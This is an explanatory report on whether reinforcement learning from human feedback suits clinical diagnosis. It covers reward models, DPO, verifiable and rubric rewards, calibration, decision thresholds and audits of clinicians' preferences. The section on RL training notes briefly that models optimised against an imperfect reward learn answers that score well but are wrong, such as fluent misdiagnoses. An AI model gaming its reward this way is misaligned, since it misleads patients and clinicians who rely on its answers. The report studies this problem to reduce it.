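# Should reinforcement learning from human feedback be used for high-stakes decisions such as clinical diagnosis?

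## What preference training does, and what a diagnosis needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of which answers are better. Raters compare answers in pairs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and an optimiser adjusts the first model until its answers score well on those predictions. Developers apply the method mainly to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. Patients and clinicians now ask these chatbots medical questions, which raises the question of whether a method built on preference suits decisions in which a mistake can kill. Clinical diagnosis is a clear test case because a diagnosis is a claim about what is happening in a patient's body, and its correctness doesn't depend on what anyone prefers.

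Suppose a 55-year-old man who is having a heart attack types that he has had a burning pain in his chest since lunch. One answer explains, clearly and warmly, that this is acid reflux and that an antacid should help. Another is clumsy and full of qualifications, but it says that the pain could be a heart attack and that he needs an electrocardiogram and a blood test now. A rater who sees only the two answers, and never learns what happened to him, can easily pick the first. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025), a critique of RLHF as a safety method, cites similar results from experiments by Wu and Aji, in which raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

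### How RLHF works

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the standard three-step recipe, which comes from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022.

The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers give a language model prompts paired with good answers, about 10,000 of them in the early recipe, and train it to predict those answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). This step is needed because a model trained only on web text can only continue a text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may carry on with the same question about Germany and Italy.

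Next, the model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater marks which is better. These judgments are the preference data. Some projects let raters indicate how strongly they prefer an answer on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers still reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. In medicine, this means that a slight improvement in phrasing is recorded the same way as the difference between a safe answer and one that would have sent a patient home with a fatal condition untreated.

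Developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer, so that it outputs one number for an answer instead of more text. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)$$

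Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. The reward model's score for an answer is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

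Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected. If the rater chose the reflux answer, training raises the score of answers like it.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing, and no particular score means "correct". If both answers name the wrong disease, one is still chosen, and the reward model still learns to score it higher. Lambert likewise notes that the chosen answer in the data is often only the better of those available.

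The last step is the reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It works towards this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

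Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, treated as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, and $D$ is the collection of prompts. The first term is the average score of the model's answers. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this movement. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what raters want, and maximising its score without limit produces bad answers that score well.

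How much the penalty protects a diagnosis depends on $\beta$. In the objective's exact solution, each answer's old probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives the man with chest pain the heart-attack answer 80% of the time and the reflux answer 20%, and the reward model scores the reflux answer one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the reflux answer rises to 40%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it reaches 65%, and with $\beta = 0.25$ it reaches 93%. A high $\beta$ preserves the starting model's accuracy, but the penalty cannot improve it, because it measures only distance from that model and not whether an answer is true.

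### Four other ways to train a model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs and drops the separate reward model. Lambert describes it as solving the same problem with fewer moving parts. The trick is to run the exact solution above backwards: if a trained model equals the old model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then one can read the reward off from how far each answer's probability has moved. Putting that into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

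$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

with the same symbols as before. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and $\beta$ again controls how readily the model departs from its starting point.

Supervised fine-tuning can also use the verified outcomes of real patients as targets. These are facts established independently of the model's answer, such as a biopsy result or what follow-up showed. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true outcome. If 20 out of 100 patients with the same findings had heart attacks, the average loss is lowest when the model gives a heart attack a probability of 20%. This training therefore pushes the model towards probabilities that match how often disease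 occurs, whereas the probability in the Bradley-Terry formula is the probability of a rater's choice. But this holds only if the targets are verified outcomes. A model fine-tuned on doctors' written notes learns what doctors write, including their mistakes.

A verifiable reward comes from checking an answer against a known result, without a rater's opinion. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, and a few lines of code extract its final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation.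 If two of eight attempts at a chest-pain case correctly diagnose a heart attack, those two each score about +1.73 and the six misses each score about −0.58. If all eight miss it, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the case. Many developers therefore discard problems that the starting model always or never solves. In a diagnostic system, that filter would remove the cases the starting model always misses.

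*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, points out that a right-or-wrong reward also ignores how the model reached its answer. A lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. This kind of reward also requires someone to know the right answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models built on preferences apply broadly but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check.

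With rubric rewards, a grader, usually another language model, checks an answer against a written list of criteria, and the reward depends on how many it meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical question from a reference answer and to label each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers then trained smaller models on the resulting scores with GRPO. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, uses rubrics for evaluation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 48,562 criteria, and a response's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

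When a rubric adds up points, an answer can miss the most important item and still earn most of the points. Suppose a rubric for the man with chest pain gives 5 points for naming a heart attack as a leading possibility, 4 for saying when to seek urgent care, 3 for asking about breathlessness, and 2 for plain language. A polished reflux answer that meets everything except the first item earns 9 points out of 14, or 64%. The grader can also make mistakes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) generally accepts imperfect rewards, but still describes rubric training as strongly dependent on the quality of the verifier.

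### The algorithm and the source of its labels

An algorithm's name describes what the optimiser does with its labels, but not where the labels came from. We therefore can't tell from the name whether a method trains a model towards approval or truth.

| Form of the training data | Labels that record taste | Labels that record a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs (a reward model or DPO) | A rater liked this answer better | This answer names the disease that the biopsy confirmed, and the other does not |
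| Targets (supervised fine-tuning) | An answer that reviewers admired | The diagnosis that follow-up established |
| Scores (GRPO and similar algorithms) | The output of a reward model fitted to raters' choices | 1 if the answer matches the confirmed diagnosis, otherwise 0 |

Lambert considers a reward model fitted to pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. It is still a Bradley-Terry model, with the same formula and loss, but a high score has a different meaning.

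Language models that draft radiology reports tend to mention changes since an earlier examination even when they have no access to one, because the human reports they learned from often include such comparisons. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) lists a project that used DPO to stop a model from inventing these comparisons while keeping its clinical accuracy. Records show whether the model had access to an earlier scan, so the preference pairs can mark a factual error rather than someone's taste in style. The review also classifies a chest X-ray project as RLHF even though its preferences came from a language model rather than from people.

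Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues write that DPO, like RLHF, still relies on preference data annotated by humans. That fairly describes common practice, but the algorithm doesn't require human annotation. Anyone judging a diagnostic system "trained with DPO" therefore has to ask who or what chose the winner of each pair, and what they knew about the patient at the time. In this report, RLHF means the usual case, in which the labels record what human raters preferred.

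### What a diagnosis needs

The numbers in this and later sections come from an invented example. An emergency department sees 10,000 patients with chest pain, and 300 of them are having heart attacks. A model reads each patient's record and either raises an alarm or clears the patient.

Two numbers describe how well it does this. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears ("healthy" here means only that they are not having a heart attack). Let the sensitivity be 95% and the specificity 60%:

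| | Heart attack | No heart attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 285 | 3,880 | 4,165 |
| Cleared | 15 | 5,820 | 5,835 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The model catches 285 of the 300 heart attacks and misses 15. It also raises 3,880 false alarms. When a doctor sees an alarm, the chance that it is real, called the positive predictive value, is 285 out of 4,165, or 6.8%. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who are not having a heart attack, is 5,820 out of 5,835, or 99.7%, so about one cleared patient in 389 is having one.

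Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used in a cardiac unit where 3,000 of 10,000 patients were having heart attacks, half of its alarms would be correct. A predictive value is therefore of little use to a hospital unless the developer also reports what share of the patients were ill.

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is an even worse guide. The model in the table is correct for 6,105 patients, or 61%. A program that clears everybody is correct for 9,700, or 97%, but misses every heart attack. A verifiable reward that gives one point for each correct yes or no would therefore score that program higher. Replacing raters' opinions with checked facts is not enough to produce a good diagnostic system; someone must also decide how heavily to penalise a missed heart attack relative to a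 false alarm.

Many models give a probability instead of an alarm. These probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 20% probability of disease, about 20% have it. If a model gives 500 patients a 20% probability of a heart attack and only 25 are having one, its estimate is four times the actual rate. Calibration alone isn't enough. If 3% of the patients in a department are having heart attacks, a model that gives every patient a 3% probability is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish those patients from the rest.

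The department needs a decision threshold, the probability of disease above which it acts. Lowering the threshold catches more heart attacks but sends more healthy people for tests, so sensitivity and specificity depend on both the model and the threshold. The threshold matches the actual risk of disease only if the model's probabilities are calibrated.

RLHF offers no obvious way to make a model's confidence well calibrated. The original proposal that assistants be helpful, honest and harmless included calibration, meaning that a model should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues doubt that preference training achieves this. A model can produce the words "I'm not sure" because they are likely words in that place, and it can choose almost at random between several answers that all sound certain. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also say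 that language models cannot introspect, which is a more contested claim. A hospital doesn't need to settle it, because it can check calibration by comparing the model's stated probabilities with how often it turns out to be right.

The RLHF objective includes none of the quantities discussed here. A reward model could learn some of them indirectly if raters knew the right diagnosis and consistently ranked it first, but whether they do needs to be measured.

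### Several signals in one system

Developers now rarely have to choose between RLHF and other training methods, because they can combine them. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of post-training, the steps that turn a raw language model into a usable product. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, went through supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then training on about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, finished with a stage that combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models. The developers of the leading commercial chatbots have not published their full training methods, so outsiders can only infer that those methods are similar.

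Medical models show the same mixture. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers used different reward pipelines for different domains. For clinical inquiry, they first used a rubric written in advance for each query, and later a new one generated during training from four other models' reference answers and the model's own current attempts. The report calls combining these separately trained skills in one model a recurring problem. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* says that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. OpenAI presents these as a way to measure its models, which is different from rewarding them in training.

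The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports research in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. But a reward signal mainly improves what it measures. In *ClinAlign* (2026), training on physician-edited rubrics improved helpfulness and safety more than depth of problem-solving.

A hospital weighing up a chatbot learns more by asking what each training signal shaped than by asking whether the developer used RLHF, since the answer to the latter will usually be yes. Raters' preferences may have shaped only the wording of the reply to the man with chest pain, or they may also have shaped which disease it named.

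## Divide the decision into facts, values and communication

A single reply to the man with chest pain may contain a question, a ranking of possible diseases, a recommended test, an instruction to go to hospital and an explanation. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a process that involves gathering information and clinical reasoning. Each part of that process can go wrong separately and has its own standard of correctness.

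| Task | Example | What makes the answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | "Are you short of breath?" | His reply could change what happens next |
| Estimating probabilities | Heart attack 10%, reflux 60% | Of patients like him, about 10% and 60% turn out to have these conditions |
| Choosing the next test | An electrocardiogram | The result could change the decision, and that is worth the test's risk, discomfort and cost |
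| Deciding when to act | "Go to hospital now" | His risk is above the threshold, and the threshold reflects how bad each kind of error would be |
| Explaining the result | "This may be your heart, because..." | The explanation is true, and he understands it well enough to act on it |

Only estimating the probabilities is purely factual. Choosing a test and deciding when to act also depend on how bad one considers each kind of harm. The explanation has to be true, but patients can judge whether it is clear, and a nurse can check by asking them to repeat the advice in their own words.

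A preference comparison covers all five tasks with a single vote, so a rater could choose the reflux answer for its diagnosis or for its tone.

### What raters are there to do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. Each role requires different raters and different checks, but developers seldom say which one they intend.

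In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every answer. The designers pick raters who tend to agree with them, test those raters on answers the designers have already marked, and overrule them when they differ. Disagreement among such raters is mostly noise, so a simple majority vote is usually enough. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when selecting raters. In a hospital, this role would suit questions of house style, such as whether a report should open with its conclusion.

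In the evidence role, raters tell the designers something they don't already know. This might be a fact, such as Coyne's example of whether a model has given the right dose of a medication. The developer should then choose raters for their expertise and can treat agreement among them as a sign that they are getting closer to the truth. A majority vote is defensible here because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

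The independence condition is a serious problem for diagnosis because three raters who are all persuaded by the same fluent wrong answer will agree perfectly. Follow-up allows a better check than agreement, since the developer can count how often each rater chose the diagnosis that turned out to be correct.

Raters can also give evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether a phrase is offensive. The raters then need to be a representative sample of that community, and the developer should keep the percentages, such as 60% who find the phrase offensive and 40% who don't, instead of recording only the majority view.

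In the authority role, raters settle a question because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a random, representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to follow. It makes no sense to remove members for disagreeing with the designers or with one another. Majority rule is the default for combining their votes, but Coyne thinks the choice of voting rule needs its own moral argument.

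These demands conflict because a company that selects raters for agreeing with it can't also claim that they represent the public. Coyne calls that combination inconsistent. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left them guessing whether to apply company policy, their own knowledge or community standards. A better way of combining ratings can't fix these problems, because they come from the choice of raters and the wording of the task.

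Coyne therefore recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. He concedes that this takes more computing and leaves open how much each dimension should count in the final reward. But any single reward already contains such weights, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately. With the weights in the rubric for the man with chest pain, an answer could earn 64% of the points without ever mentioning a heart attack.

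He also warns that developers may advertise expert or public judgement while keeping control themselves, which makes the raters seem responsible for harm. A hospital told that "physicians trained this model" should ask what the physicians judged and whether the company dropped any who disagreed with it.

Coyne's framework covers what role people's judgements should have, but not whether something better is available. For the probability of a heart attack, something better usually is available, because one can find out whether the patient had one.

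### The threshold for acting

Let $p$ be the probability that the man is having a heart attack. Let $C_{FN}$ be the cost of a false negative, meaning the extra harm if the hospital sends him home with a heart attack instead of catching it. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false positive, the harm of a needless work-up (the blood tests, hours of waiting and possible complications). Sending him home has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Working him up has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. The hospital should act when sending him home would cost more:

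$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$$

Adding $p\,C_{FP}$ to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the decision threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a missed heart attack is 49 times as bad as a needless work-up, the threshold for ordering a work-up is 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put a monetary value on a life.

Pauker and Kassirer introduced this way of thinking to medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* explains it using the values of the four possible outcomes for a patient who is either ill or not and either treated or not. Each of the two costs above is the difference between two of these values.

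One can also run the formula backwards to infer someone's values from their choices. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who wouldn't do more than 10 prostate biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. This 10% threshold means the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A patient with school-age children might want a lower threshold, and one who dislikes invasive procedures might want a higher one. The threshold also depends on the disease. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy.

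The emergency department example shows how much depends on this ratio. Among 10,000 patients, the department's model misses 15 of 300 heart attacks and raises 3,880 false alarms. The table gives the total harm of three policies, expressed as an equivalent number of needless work-ups.

| A missed heart attack is as bad as | Implied threshold | Follow the model's alarms | Work up everyone | Work up nobody |
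|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 needless work-ups | 10% | 4,015 | 9,700 | **2,700** |
| 49 needless work-ups | 2% | **4,615** | 9,700 | 14,700 |
| 999 needless work-ups | 0.1% | 18,865 | **9,700** | 299,700 |

The patients and the model's errors are the same in every row, yet the best policy is different each time. Following these alarms is the best of the three policies only if a missed heart attack is between about 14 and 388 times as bad as a needless work-up. (A model that gives probabilities could move its alarm to suit the ratio, which is a good reason to ask for probabilities.)

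The ratio also affects which test to order. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the general point that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient. Suppose the man's risk is 10%, and a test has the same 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity as the model. A negative result would lower his risk to 0.9%, under the 2% threshold, and he could go home. If his risk were 40%, a negative result would lower it only to 5.3%, so he would need a further work-up whatever the result, and the doctor might as well skip the test.

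### Who gets to choose the 49

The 2% in this example matches a published testing threshold. In *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005) used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a threshold of 2.0% for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. They then estimated each new patient's risk by finding earlier patients with the same eight characteristics, such as age, sweating and certain changes on the electrocardiogram, and counting how many had the syndrome.

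Follow-up could test those estimates. The matching method estimated a risk below 2% for 1,670 of 7,059 patients, and 1.7% of those patients developed the syndrome within 30 days. An older equation estimated a risk above 30% for 1,646 patients, but only 16.2% of them had the syndrome.

Follow-up studies can't show in the same way that 49 is the correct ratio. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a Dutch survey, argues that science won't settle how many referrals are acceptable for each missed case, and that people outside medicine should join the discussion. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* cites a Dutch survey in which most general practitioners would accept up to 50 unnecessary referrals for each coronary case. That is close to the invented 49, but it only shows what those doctors would tolerate.

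Many emergency doctors disagree with their own professional body about how many missed cardiac events are acceptable. The American College of Emergency Physicians' 2018 policy accepts that 1% to 2% of patients sent home may have a major cardiac event within 30 days. ACEP Now's *How to Manage Suspected Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* explains that the committee thought 2% more realistic than the rate below 1% that most emergency physicians aim for. *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event* (Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 31% of 126 people surveyed at an emergency medicine conference were comfortable with the policy, and half wanted a rate between 0.01% and 0.1%.

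This was a small, self-selected group, and a miss rate differs from a threshold because it is an average over everyone sent home, most of whom are well below the threshold. Still, the survey points to a problem with using clinicians' preferences to set the ratio. Samuels and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits may help explain the caution, although they didn't ask for reasons. If such clinicians rated a model's advice, the reward model could learn their legal worries as if they were facts about the patient's heart.

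Patients should have a say here because both kinds of error harm them, and the public should because it pays for the tests and waits for them too. But their preferences are hard to measure. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, Hollinghurst, Banks and colleagues (2016) asked 3,469 people in British waiting rooms whether they would want a test for symptoms that carried a given risk of cancer. At a 1% risk, 87% said yes, and at a 10% risk, 89% did. Taken literally, these answers imply that most of them consider a missed cancer at least 99 times as bad as a needless test. But the answers barely changed when the risk rose tenfold, so many people may have ignored the number.

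*Patient preferences for investigating cancer-related symptoms in Australian general practice* found a different result by having people choose between tests with different costs and waiting times. Waiting time and cost mattered most, and people were more inclined to decline testing when the risk was 1% or less, even though the researchers didn't show them the percentage. A hospital that wants the public's view on a threshold should therefore describe the consequences of each option, including delays for other patients, rather than hold a quick vote on which chatbot reply sounds better.

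A public body or hospital can set a default, and a patient who understands the risk can choose differently. A hospital should worry if a model's training has already fixed that choice and nobody has been told. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, argue that RLHF changes the question from which values a model contains to whose values they are. They note that the raters for InstructGPT were a team of about 40 contractors.

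Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tested this with 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. They asked 25 physicians to decide each case, and asked 12 language models ten times each. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet each model tended to repeat its answer, and was no less consistent on these cases than on the others. Most models' overall priorities fell within the range found among the physicians. But patients can look for another doctor, while a hospital that uses a single model applies the same priorities to everyone.

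The test forced a choice between two options, which makes the models look more rigid than they need to be in practice. When physicians disagree, a model can describe both options and ask what the patient cares about. It shouldn't pick one at random to mirror the disagreement. The hospital also needs to know which option the model favors by default, and *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes these leanings as opaque to physicians and patients. It discusses a proposal for labels that would disclose them, but notes that the benchmarks needed to fill them in don't yet exist.

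### Four questions for sorting the parts

Someone choosing a training signal can ask four questions about each part of a decision. Is there a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion? Does that fact later become known? Can a rater see it in the answer? How much harm would an unnoticed error do?

If no such fact exists, somebody has to make a choice, and the developer should ask who is entitled to make it. If the fact exists and becomes known, the developer should train on it directly. If it exists but rarely becomes known, expert judgement may be the best evidence available, provided that the experts have the information they need. A rater who reads only the text of the reflux answer can judge whether it uses plain language or tells the man when to seek help, but can't tell whether the diagnosis is correct, because the text doesn't include his electrocardiogram.

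The amount of checking to demand depends on how much harm an unnoticed error could do. Raters can judge the greeting in an appointment reminder without being audited. If a hidden error could kill someone, the developer should seek data on outcomes even when the raters seem reliable.

The table applies these questions to five decisions.

| Decision | A fact apart from opinion? | Does it come to light? | Can a rater see it in the answer? | Cost of an unnoticed error | What to train on |
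|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a biopsy | Yes: whether the tissue is cancerous | Often, through surgery, further tests or the course of the disease | No; a specialist needs the slide | Untreated cancer, or needless surgery | Verified outcomes |
| Diagnosing depression | Partly: the suffering is real, but experts wrote the criteria | Only partly; no independent test exists | An expert can judge it with the full interview | Untreated illness, or needless medication | Separate expert assessments, keeping their disagreements |
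| Granting bail | Yes: whether the person returns to court or commits a crime | Only if the court releases the person | No | Jail for someone who would have come back | Court records for the risk; the law for the threshold |
| Granting a loan | Yes: whether the borrower repays | Only if the lender lends | No | A refusal to someone who would have repaid | Repayment records for the risk; lawful lending policy for the threshold |
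| Discussing end-of-life options | Yes for the prognosis, no for the best choice | The prognosis does | Clarity and kindness, yes; the prognosis, no | Treatment that the patient didn't want | Outcomes for the prognosis; patients' and families' ratings for the wording |

Bail and lending decisions, like the chest-pain decision, combine a forecast that events can prove wrong with a threshold that depends on how harmful each kind of error is. But in bail and lending, the errors that stay hidden are the overly cautious ones, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court or a rejected applicant would have repaid. In the emergency department, negative tests usually reveal a needless work-up, while a missed heart attack may go unrecorded if the patient dies at home or goes to another hospital. Researchers call this general problem selective labels. A model trained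 on the available outcomes can inherit the blind spots of whoever made the earlier decisions.

The decisions also differ in who may set the threshold. A lender risks its own money and can set its own policy within the law. A bail decision weighs a defendant's liberty against other people's safety, so neither side's preference can settle the threshold, and a legislature or court has to set it. In medicine, the patient who undergoes a test is usually the one who benefits from it, and so has a much stronger claim to choose.

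Depression is the hardest case for the sorting test. A panel of psychiatrists can judge whether someone meets the written criteria, but no blood test or scan can prove the panel right or wrong, so expert judgement has to serve as the reference standard. Even so, a psychiatrist who interviews the patient and applies the criteria before seeing the model's answer gives better evidence than one who picks the more convincing of two write-ups, as in ordinary preference data.

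### Whether facts and values come apart in medicine

One objection to dividing facts from values is that medical facts already have values built into them. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping probabilities and values apart, but they also supply some of the best examples against a clean division. Doctors estimate kidney function with an equation based on creatinine, a substance in the blood. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black. This was meant to make the equation more accurate, but hospitals began to challenge the adjustment in 2020 because of concerns that included delays in qualifying for a transplant. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy against fairness. Choosing that balance was a value judgement, as was the earlier choice to pursue accuracy alone.

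Definitions raise the same difficulty. Yu and colleagues describe a short 14-year-old boy whose growth hormone peaks at 8 in a stimulation test. The normal level is above 10 in the United States but above 7 in many other countries, so by this measurement alone he would be considered deficient only in the United States. Physicians also disagree about which values a decision involves. When Chandak and colleagues had eight physicians label which ethical values each option in their dilemmas promoted or violated, pairs agreed only 59% of the time.

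The threshold formula also simplifies by assuming that the probability of disease and the harm of missing it are independent. *The threshold model revisited* also covers the case in which they aren't. For instance, the signs that make a heart attack more probable may also indicate a larger one, which would be worse to miss. The harm then has to vary with the probability, so a single ratio of 49 won't suit every patient.

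These examples show that values enter when someone chooses what to predict, where to put the cut-off and whose records to use, so a developer can't collect the facts first and add values at the end. But once those choices are fixed, the probability is a matter of fact. If a hospital defines a heart attack by stated criteria and counts cases within 30 days, whether 2% of a group of patients have one doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

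The kidney equation is also a reason to keep the parts separate. Critics could object to the race adjustment because it was written into the equation, where researchers could remove it and measure what changed. If a language model had learned the same adjustment from raters' preferences, there would have been no explicit term for critics to identify. A developer should therefore state which outcome the model predicts, who chose the definition and where the threshold came from. A hospital abroad can then see that a model trained on the American cut-off would classify the 14-year-old as deficient, while the hospital's own doctors would consider his result normal.

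## Check whether clinicians' preferences pick the correct diagnosis

A developer who trains a diagnostic model on clinicians' choices treats those choices as evidence of what is wrong with patients. Before training, the developer can measure how reliable that evidence is by asking clinicians to choose between answers to past cases with known outcomes. A few hundred pairs of answers are enough for a first estimate.

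### Setting up the audit

The audit needs cases with verified outcomes. In the chest-pain example, the emergency department would review past visits, using blood tests, scans and 30-day follow-up to establish who was having a heart attack. The people making that judgment must not see the model's answers. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which the clinician's diagnosis appeared on an AI system's list 84.2% of the time and was its first suggestion 60.9% of the time. Because the clinicians could see the list when they made their diagnoses, the review treats these figures as measures of agreement with the AI system rather than of its accuracy.

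It's better to draw 200 visits with heart attacks and 200 without than to draw 400 at random, and to report the accuracy for each group. Only about 12 of 400 random visits would be heart attacks, so a clinician who always preferred the more reassuring answer would score 97%, the same as the program that clears everybody.

Each case then needs two answers, exactly one of which gives the correct diagnosis. If both are right or both are wrong, the clinician can't choose a correct diagnosis over an incorrect one. The wrong answers should be mistakes that the developer's model has made, because clinicians will easily reject absurd ones.

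Style has to vary independently of correctness. If the correct answer is usually longer, a clinician who simply likes long answers will look like a good diagnostician. One way to avoid this is to write two versions of each pair of answers, swapping length and confident tone between the answers, and to show the versions to different clinicians.

The clinicians choose without knowing the outcome or which model wrote which answer. They should have the same instructions and patient information that the raters will have in training. If those raters will see only the text of the answers, an audit that also shows clinicians the electrocardiogram will overestimate how often the raters pick the correct diagnosis.

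After each choice, it's worth asking the clinician which diagnosis is more likely to be correct. If clinicians do well on this question but badly on the first, they have the knowledge, but a general question about preference doesn't draw on it. The developer could fix this by changing the question. If they do badly on both, they need more information about the patient, or the developer needs a different source of labels.

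Suppose the clinicians choose correctly in 300 of the 400 pairs:

| Type of pair | Pairs | Correct choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer is longer and more confident | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All other pairs | 300 | 255 | 85% |
| Total | 400 | 300 | 75% |

The 75% can be tolerable if the mistakes are random, since random mistakes tend to cancel out when a reward model learns from many pairs. Mistakes in the same direction don't, so the developer should worry less about overall accuracy than about any important type of case in which accuracy is near or below 50%.

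With only 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around the 45% runs from about 35% to 55%, so the department can't conclude that its clinicians do worse than a coin toss on these pairs. They clearly do worse on them than on the others, where the interval runs from 81% to 89%. The department would need about 800 pairs of the first type to tell 45% from 50% reliably. It would also need many clinicians, because 400 choices by four people mostly reflect those four people's habits.

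### What more votes can fix

An obvious response to unreliable raters is a majority vote but, as the jury theorem implies, it helps only where each rater is right more often than not. If three raters are each right with probability $p$ and make independent mistakes, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. This gives 84% for $p = 0.75$, an improvement, but 43% for $p = 0.45$, a slight decline.

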